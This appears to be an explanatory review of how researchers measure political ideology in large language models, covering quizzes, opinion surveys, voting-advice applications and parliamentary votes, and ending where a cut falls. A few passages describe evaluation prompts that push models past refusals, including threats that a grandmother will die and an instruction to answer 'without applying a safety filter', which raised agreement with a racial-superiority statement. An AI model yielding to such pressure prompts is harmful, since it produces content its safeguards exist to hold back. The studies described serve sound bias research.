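# Ideology in large language models: how it is measured and what has been found

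## What does it mean to say that a language model has an ideology?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to look things up, summarise the news and ask about politics. Since 2023, researchers have been studying whether the answers express an ideology, meaning a connected set of political or social positions and ways of describing the world. Researchers use "ideology" and "political bias" for several different properties of text, and a model's answers can have one without the others. Telling these properties apart requires some understanding of how an LLM produces an answer.

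### How an LLM produces an answer

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large collection of text (web pages, books, encyclopedias, social media). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They first train it on example answers. They then collect judgments, from people or from another model, about which of two answers is better, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual aim is an assistant that is harmless,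 helpful and honest. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that these aims already have political content.

Most studies of ideology look at tuned models, partly because base models are hard to question. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tried some base models in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* but left them out of the results because they gave no reliable answers.

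Even a tuned model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If "agree" has a probability of 70% and "disagree" has 30%, about three runs in ten will produce "disagree", and a researcher who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is the more likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely word. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 answers to every prompt and counted a position only where one side clearly prevailed. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, set the temperature to zero and got nearly identical answers on repetition. This makes the data more consistent but doesn't show how often the model would answer differently at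 a higher temperature.

A model on its own has only its parameters and the prompt, which is the text it is given. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a collection of documents, the corpus, which might be a company's files, a set of medical papers or the open web. A component called the retriever searches the corpus for passages relevant to the question, often by converting the question and the passages into lists of numbers (embeddings) and picking the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system adds those passages to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Developers use RAG to supply recent or specialist facts and to cut down on invented ones. What the corpus contains and which passages the retriever picks can also influence the politics of the answer. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional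 Analysis* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored how ideological discourses affect a model that uses RAG.

### Stance and worldview

A stance is a position for or against one proposition, and it is the simplest thing to look for in an answer to a policy question. For example, "Yes, it should go up" is a stance on whether the government should raise the minimum wage. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers on viewpoints in text and describes a stance as always having a target: a person, a policy, an event or a claim. Stance is separate from the mood of the text. One of the paper's examples is a pro-gun debate post with negative, fearful wording, which warns that a firearm ban will only cause the deaths of innocent citizens.

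A person's stance on one policy is a poor guide to the rest of their politics. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage may also want lower income tax and more police. Ceron and colleagues therefore distinguish political bias from a political worldview. A model shows political bias when its answers have a distinct preference on a particular policy and that preference is reliable, meaning it stays the same when the question is reworded. A model that agrees with both "the minimum wage should rise" and "the minimum wage should not rise" shows only a tendency to agree, not a preference about wages. A worldview also requires consistency across related answers, either within a broad policy area such as welfare or along a general leaning to left or right.

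Ceron and colleagues applied the distinction to six models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Meta's Llama 2, using statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. The larger models' reliable answers favoured the welfare state and environmental protection, which are left-wing positions, but also law and order, which is a right-wing one. Their answers on migration had no clear direction. The researchers concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview. These models are now old, so the distinction is more useful today than the particular result.

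Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use a similar standard. They adopt the usual political science definition of an ideology as a set of interconnected and stable political ideas, and infer that a model arguing for both sides would not count as ideological or even as politically biased. Most people would fail this test. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. The others mostly look moderate, but voters can get the same moderate average score by having no opinions, mild ones, or strong ones that cancel each other out. A model whose answers average out near the centre might likewise have no strong views on anything, or strong views that cancel out. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American voters, judges and legislators, they found something closer to the latter,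 with the same model to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

### Slant without a stance

A text can decline to take any position and still tilt. Suppose a chatbot gives this reply to the minimum-wage question (the example is invented):

> Economists disagree about raising the minimum wage. Supporters point out that it would help millions of struggling families pay the rent. Critics claim that it could cost some jobs.

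This reply takes no stance and gives each side one sentence, so anyone sorting answers into "for" and "against" would have to mark it neutral. But "point out" treats what follows as true, while "claim" casts doubt on it. The reply describes the benefit in terms of families and rent, but the drawback only as a vague possibility. It doesn't mention the small firms that would pay the higher wage. If critics instead pointed out that thousands of waiters would lose their jobs, and supporters claimed that some workers might earn a little more, the reply would be just as neutral in stance but would lean toward the critics.

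Slant is a systematic tilt of this kind towards one political side, whether in the positions taken, the facts selected or the wording. The tilt has to be systematic because a single lopsided paragraph could be due to chance. Much slant comes from framing, the choice of which facts, words and causes to put forward. Daffara and colleagues divide framing into selecting what to present, stressing parts of it, and arranging the material so that one thing looks like the whole and another like a detail. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser split between content (what a text says) and style (how it says it). Leaving out the small firms is a matter of content, and using the verb "claim" is a matter of style. The paper tested eleven models and found that those that agreed on a topic still put forward different details.

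Many signals of slant are small. Daffara and colleagues list one-sided terms such as "pro-life", verbs such as "reveal" that presuppose the truth of what follows, hedges such as "possibly", and constructions such as "mistakes were made", which omit who made them. None of these proves slant on its own, since a hedge, for example, may accurately reflect uncertainty.

Researchers have not settled on one definition. According to *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), a review of 115 datasets found that most rely on varying and often unstated definitions of bias. A finding that a model "is biased" may therefore refer to a stance, to framing or to single words, and readers have to check the methods section to learn which.

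### Ideology as a pattern of language

Discourse analysts, who study how language use shapes and maintains social relations, use the term more broadly. In *Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (2025), Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan describe "ideological discourses" as representations of the world that a group shares, that language conveys implicitly, and that give some people an advantage over others. Their examples include the assumptions that immigrants are threats and that growth is always desirable. People rarely state such assumptions outright, so analysts look for them in words that repeatedly occur together across many texts. Salari and colleagues applied this method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), using papers on COVID-19 treatments.

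Both versions of the minimum-wage reply share an assumption of this sort. Each treats pay as a matter of costs and benefits, weighing jobs against rent money, and neither discusses what an employer owes a worker or who has the power to set wages. Many replies like these would together present work as something with a market price, whichever side each reply favoured, and a count of stances would not show this.

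Researchers disagree about whether widely shared beliefs can be ideological. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, follow the linguist Teun van Dijk in holding that a belief everyone shares is not ideological, because ideologies belong to groups whose interests conflict. Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan are more willing to count widely accepted beliefs as ideological, and observe that dominant discourses tend to be taken for facts. This matters for work on LLMs because comparing the models and sources in a study with one another cannot reveal an assumption they all share.

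Joseph and colleagues also limit ideology to values, attitudes, beliefs and the reasons people give for their beliefs. They treat an expressed stance as behaviour, which depends on social identity and setting as well as ideology, and framing as selection that draws on an ideology. On this view, stance and slant are evidence of an ideology but not part of it. That seems right, though most of the literature on LLMs uses the word more loosely.

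### Left, right and a second axis

Most studies report their results as positions on a line from left to right, or on a map. Broadly, left-wing politics favours social equality and progressive change, and right-wing politics favours tradition, free markets or established hierarchies. Support for a higher minimum wage, for example, normally counts as left-wing.

A single left-right scale poorly describes someone who wants both high taxes and strict policing, because the left-wing view offsets the right-wing one and places the person in the middle. The common solution is to add a second axis. The economic axis keeps the names left and right and covers taxes, markets and redistribution. The social axis runs from libertarian, for those who want the state to leave private life alone, to authoritarian. The minimum wage, for example, concerns only the economic axis. The British psychologist Hans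 Eysenck proposed a scheme close to this in 1954, and the American libertarian activist David Nolan drew a related chart in 1969. The version LLM researchers have used most often is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that dates from 2000.

Both schemes and many of their refinements come from Western party politics. Faulborn and colleagues use an economic and a cultural dimension because research on public opinion in the United States supports those two. Ceron and colleagues take their eight policy areas from a Swiss voting-advice site, although the areas resemble the categories of Europe-wide surveys. Where parties divide mainly over religion, language or relations with a powerful neighbour, a model's position in these schemes may not match any political camp that a local voter would recognise. Joseph and colleagues call such dimensions blunt instruments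 even within the United States. Their example is two posts from the protests of 2020, one complaining about tweets that put all white people "into one box" and the other backing Black Lives Matter. A left-right scale can separate the posts, but it doesn't show that each belongs to a distinct and fairly elaborate way of thinking about race.

The labels on the axes can also mislead. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political tests and compared the scales. The economic scales agreed closely. But the social axis of the Political Compass had almost no correlation with the authority scale of another test, SapplyValues (0.03), while it correlated strongly with that test's scale of cultural progressivism (0.72). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that for LLMs this axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority.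 However, they also found a strong correlation (0.74) between the axis and the authority scale of the third test, 8Values, which complicates that conclusion. The discrepancy may be partly due to the tests defining authority differently.

### Whether the model believes any of it

None of these senses of ideology requires a model to believe anything. Aldahoul and colleagues explicitly define "LLM ideology" by behaviour, as shorthand for the fairly stable patterns in an LLM's answers when it is asked many political questions, many times. Researchers can locate these patterns in the same spaces that political scientists use for people. Political scientists already study legislators in a similar way, estimating ideology from recorded votes without access to the legislators' private views. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because, they argue, bias means deviation from a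 neutral point, and nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to measure that deviation.

Aldahoul and colleagues also describe the limits of the comparison with legislators. People feel some pressure to be consistent, because contradictions are uncomfortable, parties expect loyalty, and inconsistency can hurt their reputations. An LLM is under no such pressure, and any consistency it shows is a by-product of its training data and tuning. Its answers also depend far more on the wording of the prompt and on any role the prompt assigns. For example, a model may show one pattern when told to answer as a member of Congress and another when told to answer as a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has no single underlying ideology to estimate, only a family of response patterns, each tied to a set of instructions. A sentence such as "this model is left-wing" is therefore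 shorthand for a claim about a particular version under particular prompts.

If a model's answers don't reflect beliefs, the reason to study them has to be their effect on readers, and the evidence for that effect is mixed. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy issue with an LLM. When the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without such instructions. Without the instructions, they detected no persuasion, and their margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. However, the experiment tested one conversation rather than years of daily use, and it measured changes of opinion on an issue, not whether people learned a lopsided set of facts about it.

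### The first studies

The field took shape in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and began with questionnaires. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and its answers came out left-leaning on 14 of them, as *POW* (2025) recounts. Feng and colleagues compared 14 models and found GPT models more liberal than the older BERT. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT 630 statements from European voting-advice sites, and its answers were closest to the positions of the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. Another group assembled 1,498 American opinion questions and found that base models leaned conservative and that models shifted left after RLHF, according to the summary in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025). Objections followed quickly, including one to a paper which reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats in the vast majority of cases.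 The critique, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, described an attempt to put the same 62 questions to the chatbot directly. The GPT-4 version refused to give opinions, as OpenAI had already said the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it to do on controversial political questions.

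## How do questionnaires place a model on a political scale?

Most studies of model ideology use closed-form tests, in which the model must pick from fixed answers such as "agree" and "disagree". The researcher gives the model a set of statements and tells it to answer each with only one of the listed options. The researcher then repeats the statements to see how much the answers vary, converts the answers into a score, and compares it with the scores of people or parties.

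Many models decline to give political opinions. When Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) questioned the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 for *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, it replied that an AI cannot hold personal opinions, and it took positions only once they told it to assume the role of a voter. Other researchers treat refusals as missing data, or as disagreement with every party. These choices affect the result, because a model may answer differently as a voter than as an assistant, and a score that leaves out refusals describes only the questions the model answered.

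### Ideology quizzes

The Political Compass Test (PCT) offers four answers to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. Its website turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and 10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. The scoring formula is proprietary, so researchers usually submit the model's answers to the site. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) instead uses a simpler score. It counts strong agreement as +2, agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2, then reverses the sign for left-wing statements so that negative scores indicate left-wing answers.

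Quizzes of this kind produced much of the early evidence. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Rozado gave eleven of them to 24 models in 2024 and found mostly left-of-centre answers. Sakhawat and colleagues more recently audited 26 models. They gave each model the PCT, the 46-statement SapplyValues and the 70-statement 8Values, ten times per test, and submitted the answers to the official scoring pages.

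On the PCT, 25 of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map. The exception was Cohere's Command R, which was left of centre economically (−1.4) but slightly authoritarian (0.6). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the centre, at −6.5 economically and −7.8 socially. xAI's Grok 4 was just left of the economic centre on the PCT (−0.4) but right of it on SapplyValues. When Sakhawat and colleagues added seven more models, one landed in the libertarian-right quarter.

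The ten runs gave similar results, with differences between models accounting for about 90% of the variation in economic scores and 96% of the variation in social scores. But this consistency holds only for one way of asking the questions. The audit put GPT-4.1 at −5.0 on the economic axis and −5.4 on the social axis, while *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the same scoring website and put the model at −8.4 and −8.1. Sakhawat and colleagues had sampled written answers at a moderately high temperature. The other study took the probabilities the model assigned to each option, averaged them over two orderings of the options, and chose the most likely answer. The second pair of coordinates would have made GPT-4.1 the most left-wing and most libertarian model in the audit. PCT coordinates are therefore useful for ranking models within one study, but comparing them across studies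 is risky.

It is also unclear what else a quiz score predicts. Sakhawat and colleagues had the 26 models rate 1,063 news articles on a scale from far left to far right, and the models' quiz positions did not significantly predict their rating errors. However, 26 models may be too few to detect a modest relationship.

### Opinion surveys

Quizzes compare a model with a zero point that their makers chose. Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model with people, because polling organisations have already asked the public the same questions. The two usual sources are the Pew Research Center and the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters.

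One way to score the answers is to ask the model each question many times and compare how often it picks each option with how often Democrats and Republicans picked it. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Shifting 30% of the answers from "strongly favour" to "somewhat favour" therefore adds much less to the distance than shifting the same 30% to "strongly oppose". A model leans Democratic on a question if its distribution is closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'.

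In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) audited 43 models separately from Aldahoul and colleagues and used a different score. For the partisan part, they chose four topics on which Americans divide sharply: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles particular issues better. One question was whether the United States should use its military to stop people crossing the border illegally. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options, and sorted the answers into pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. When a model refused, they tried a second prompt meant to get past the refusal.

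The score starts from direction, which is the number of pro-Democratic answers minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (all Republican) to +1 (all Democratic). The researchers then shrink it if the answers are inconsistent, using entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the three categories:

> entropy H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)
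>
> weighted score = direction × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of answers in each category. H is zero when all the answers fall into one category and reaches its maximum of log₂ 3 (about 1.58) when they are evenly spread. Suppose a model gives seven pro-Democratic answers, one pro-Republican and two neutral. Its direction is (7 − 1) / 10 = 0.6. Its entropy is about 1.16, or 73% of the maximum, so the weighted score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.16.

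Peng and colleagues could score 41 of the 43 models. The scores averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 (a version of Google's Gemma 2) to 1.00 (Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM2.5). They labelled 10 models left-leaning (above 0.4), 19 centre-left (0 to 0.4) and 12 centre-right (−0.4 to 0).

The penalty for inconsistency is so heavy that the model in the example, which favours the Democrats seven to one, is labelled centre-left. A low score can mean moderate answers or a mixture of partisan answers from both sides. On average, the models gave usable answers only 66% of the time. Closed commercial models did so less often (45%) than open ones (76%), so the scores of the best-known products rest on fewer answers. All the models date from 2023 and 2024.

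### Voting advice applications

European studies more often use voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties before an election. Germany's is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). It had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election, and the parties supplied their own positions on each. Researchers can easily have a model answer the statements instead of a voter and compare its answers with the parties' positions.

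Under the scoring rule published in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a user gets 2 points for giving the same answer as a party, 1 point for an answer one step away (neutral against agree or disagree), and 0 for the opposite answer. Statements the user marks as important count double, and skipped statements don't count. The percentage agreement is the points scored divided by the maximum possible.

The table applies the rule to four statements from the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat. The model's answers and the two parties are invented.

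| Statement | Model | Party A | Points | Party B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a general speed limit on motorways | agree | agree | 2 | disagree | 0 |
| Return to nuclear power | neutral | disagree | 1 | agree | 1 |
| Raise the top rate of income tax | agree | agree | 2 | neutral | 1 |
| Keep the constitutional limit on public debt | agree | disagree | 0 | agree | 2 |
| Total | | | 5 of 8 | | 4 of 8 |
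| Agreement | | | 62.5% | | 50% |

The model is closer to Party A. If it marked the debt limit as important, however, that statement would be worth up to 4 points, and Party B would lead by 6 points to 5, out of a possible 10. Some researchers count only exact matches, which would give 50% for Party A and 25% for Party B. Percentages from studies with different rules therefore can't be compared directly. Switzerland's Smartvote instead gives the answers "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" the values 100, 75, 25 and 0. It adds up the distances between two people's answers, converts the total to a percentage of the largest possible distance, and subtracts that from 100 (Smartvote, 2026).

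Under the Wahl-O-Mat rule, someone who answers "neutral" to every statement gets at least 1 point out of 2 on each, and so scores at least 50% agreement with every party. Agreement of 50% can therefore mean no opinion, and only figures well below it show that a model tends to oppose a party.

Dormuth and colleagues gave the 2025 statements to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models five times each and scored the answers with the official formula. Average agreement was 79% with the Greens, 77% with the Social Democrats, 76% with the Left, 47% with the Christian Democrats, 45% with the liberal FDP and 28% with the far-right AfD. A user who answered "neutral" to every statement would score 50%, so the models' answers went clearly against the AfD's programme but not especially against the Christian Democrats'. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, ran each statement 100 times,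 counted only exact matches, and found the same ordering. When they asked in German, ChatGPT matched the Greens on 84% of statements, the Christian Democrats on 45% and the AfD on 26%. The Greens also came first in the 2023 results of Hartmann and colleagues.

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the same 38 statements to test whether larger models are more left-wing. They tested seven open models in German and English and computed each one's agreement with the parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament. They then allocated seats in an imaginary Bundestag according to the model's agreement with each party, gave the parties positions from −1 to 1 in seating order (the Left, Social Democrats, Greens, Christian Democrats, AfD), and averaged the positions over the seats. The smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, came out 9% left of centre. Those with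 32 billion came out 14% left, and the larger ones 22%.

The scale counts the Greens as 0 because they sit in the middle of the five parties, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would score as perfectly centrist. The evidence on model size is thin, because the group of larger models consists of two versions of Meta's Llama. Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of size among the open models in their much bigger sample. Larger models may lean further left within some families, but these two studies don't establish a general rule.

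In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues collected answers to statements from Danish candidate tests from several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers placed all the models at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's report *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

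### Votes in parliaments and referendums

The editors of a voting advice application choose its few dozen statements, whereas parliaments vote on thousands of proposals and record how each party voted. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain for *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They removed the introductions and justifications, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action. They then told each model to vote for or against each motion, and let it abstain on the Spanish ones, as Spain's parliament allows.

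The simplest score is the share of motions on which a model votes the same way as a party. In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with conservative and far-right ones, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of European party politics. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to rate parties on an economic left-right axis and on a social one, known as GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The survey doesn't rate LLMs, so the researchers estimated their ratings. They fitted a regression that predicts parties' expert ratings from their votes, then applied it to each LLM's votes. To check the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings using a regression fitted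 to the others. These predictions accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the expert ratings.

The map and the agreement scores don't fully match. On Dutch motions, the models scored near the middle of the 0-to-10 scales, at about 4 to 6 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the social one. Yet they often voted with the Dutch progressive parties, which score 1 to 2 on the social axis. One possible reason is that the regression was fitted only to parties, which vote in fairly coherent blocs. A model whose votes combine left-wing preferences with a lot of noise would probably land near the middle, so the map may understate how far the models lean.

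In another experiment, Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed each motion, changing only the party's name and not the text. Most models supported a motion less often when it was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. Some of the models' agreement with the left may therefore depend on which party they assume wrote the motion, even though the main test left the names out. Most of the models in the study are small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results may not apply to current models.

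Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested newer models and found that the lean depends on the kind of question. He first put Smartvote questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's average position, and agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Eight models gave enough answers to analyse. They had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the party called The Centre on the questionnaire, but agreed with The Centre 22 points more on the referendums.

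Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but become cautious when they see the costs of a concrete bill. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, voted no on 94% and 83% of the referendums, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them most, even if it isn't conservative in any other sense. Similarly, a model inclined to vote yes on parliamentary motions will tend to agree with the parties that vote yes most often.

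The models may instead have read about the referendums in training and repeated the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 98% of them. Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift towards the centre parties, but it could if those parties were usually on the winning side, because a model that repeated the results would then agree with them most. He did find some evidence against memory: agreement with the popular vote did not drop significantly on referendums held after a model's release, although there were few such votes. The study gives good reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a forecast of how a model would judge a bill, but results from eight models in one country can't establish whether the lean disappears in practice.

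### What counts as the centre

Nearly all the questionnaires place most models left of centre, across different countries, models and scoring rules. Exceptions include Command R on the social axis, Grok 4 on one economic scale and the dozen centre-right models in the audit by Peng and colleagues. It is harder to say how far left the models lean, because each type of test has its own centre.

On the PCT, the website's formula sets the centre. Without scores from a representative sample of people, there is no way to tell whether a model at −5 is far to the left of the public or only slightly. In the American surveys, the centre is the midpoint between two parties. Kurtulus and Kruspe point out that views that look centre-left in the United States can be close to the mainstream in Germany. In the Swiss study, the centre is the average member of a parliament in which the right-wing Swiss People's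 Party is the largest group, with 58 of the 184 members. A model could be to the left of that average and still be near the middle of the range of parties. Voting advice applications have no centre of their own. They show which parties a model agrees with, but parties often hold sharper positions than their voters.

None of these tests measures how a chatbot advises voters. In the Danish study, Brandl and colleagues also asked models to recommend parties to fictitious voters constructed from real candidates' answers. The models disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, but also the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, compared Gemini's advice to German voters with a standard calculation that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about. Gemini recommended the AfD about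 1.5 times as often as the calculation did, and hardly ever recommended the Left. The Wahl-O-Mat studies would suggest nearly the opposite, although they tested other models.

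## Are questionnaire results stable enough to describe the model?

A questionnaire score describes a model only if it stays roughly the same when irrelevant features of the test change. If a model scores as left-wing when the answer options are labelled with letters and as centrist when they are labelled with numbers, its score partly reflects the labels. Repeating an identical prompt, as Sakhawat and colleagues did, can't reveal this problem.

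The order of the options is clearly irrelevant, but the politics of the person asking are a harder case. If a model answers conservatives and progressives differently, the difference may reflect how it would really treat those users.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made an influential early version of the objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test (PCT) to a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, and only three checked whether the results held when the prompt changed.

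Röttger and colleagues showed ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each Political Compass Test statement with its four options, but didn't tell them to pick one. Four of the models never picked an option and a fifth did so once. A Mistral model picked one most often, for 76% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the answers that didn't fit the format. Of these, 95% included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion and 63% gave arguments for both sides, but only 6% were outright refusals. Most of these answers were therefore substantive, but the test has no option for them.

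The researchers also tried four increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never chose an answer. Llama 2 complied with the plain instructions but stopped once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A forced score therefore describes what a model picks under one kind of pressure, though the model may usually decline to choose. The score also may not carry over to other tasks. When two of the models had to write opinion pieces instead, they reversed their position on about a third of the statements, always from agreement to disagreement.

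These models are old, and newer ones comply more readily. In Törnberg and Schimmel's 2026 experiments, described below, only about 7% of the answers to the standard questionnaires were unusable. But their prompt required an answer of exactly one letter, so this doesn't show how newer models would respond without that restriction.

### Rewording the question

Röttger and colleagues next took two models that did give valid answers and changed only the question in front of each statement, using ten wordings with roughly the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when they asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its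 "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Both models still stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten wordings.

The PCT may be partly at fault. Faulborn and colleagues point out that there is little documentation of how its makers developed or tested the statements, and that some have little to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). Törnberg and Schimmel also counted 36 statements where agreement is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing one, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score further to the right.

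Faulborn and colleagues built a measure to avoid these problems. They added statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, which made 89 in total. GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of each statement, a rewording and a political opposite. With ten different openings, this gave 30 versions of every question. The researchers put each version to 11 models three times and collected 88,110 answers. They scored left-wing and right-wing statements separately and then combined the two:

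> bias towards a side = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements + neutral answers)
>
> total = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left bias is 0.4. If it also agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right bias is −0.2, and the total is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides, so its total is zero.

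The instruction-tuned models leaned left, apart from GPT-4, which was close to the centre, and no opening moved them to the right. The base models averaged about zero because left-wing and right-wing scores offset each other. For example, the base version of Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement". Instruction tuning thus moved the open models to the left and made their answers less dependent on the opening.

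The size of the lean depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the PCT than on the World Values Survey statements, and the two questionnaires ranked the 11 models similarly but not identically (rank correlations of 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.60 on the cultural one). On welfare, GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, but also with the survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. The researchers also discarded about a third of the answers because their stance classifier was unsure of them. If those were mostly hedged answers, the remaining ones would make the models look more partisan than they are.

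### Order, labels and language

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied eight features of the PCT at once: the language (14 in all), the text placed before the statement, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the labels on the options, the order of the options, the length of any political role assigned to the model, and the wording of that role. They sampled 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample so that every setting appears often enough to compare. Each language, for example, appeared in about 21 configurations.

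They put all 62 statements to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in each configuration. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the four options, rather than a single answer, and used these probabilities to calculate the average score. This required the website's secret scoring formula, which they recovered by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out the weights. Their version matched the site's scores to within a few thousandths of a point.

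Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to 10. Instruction wording, labels and option order also mattered. Running the models at lower numerical precision, which saves memory, made little difference. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic axis with no assigned role, so a shift of 0.8 points wouldn't move it across the centre, but it could easily change its rank among similar models.

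The order of the answer options and the wording of the instructions can both shift a model's score substantially. With the options in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score about 4.4 on the authoritarian side of the social axis, regardless of what the statements were. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by averaging over four arrangements of options and labels, so such a model would score zero. A study that uses only one arrangement doesn't correct for it. In a separate experiment, the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. Telling them to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" was associated with a shift of 0.6 to 3.1 points towards authoritarianism. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by more than one step on the four-step scale.

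Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. The most likely answer may be only slightly more likely than the next, and a small change of wording can make a different answer the most likely. Debevc and colleagues found that, in the larger models, lowering the temperature reduced the variation between runs but increased the variation between prompts, leaving total uncertainty about the same.

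After averaging, the larger models still scored as libertarian-left. In the largest Gemma model, the most likely answer was left-wing on 71% of the economic statements and libertarian on 70% of the social ones, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both, and it was near the centre of the map only because its answers were unrelated to the statements.

### The model's guess about the auditor

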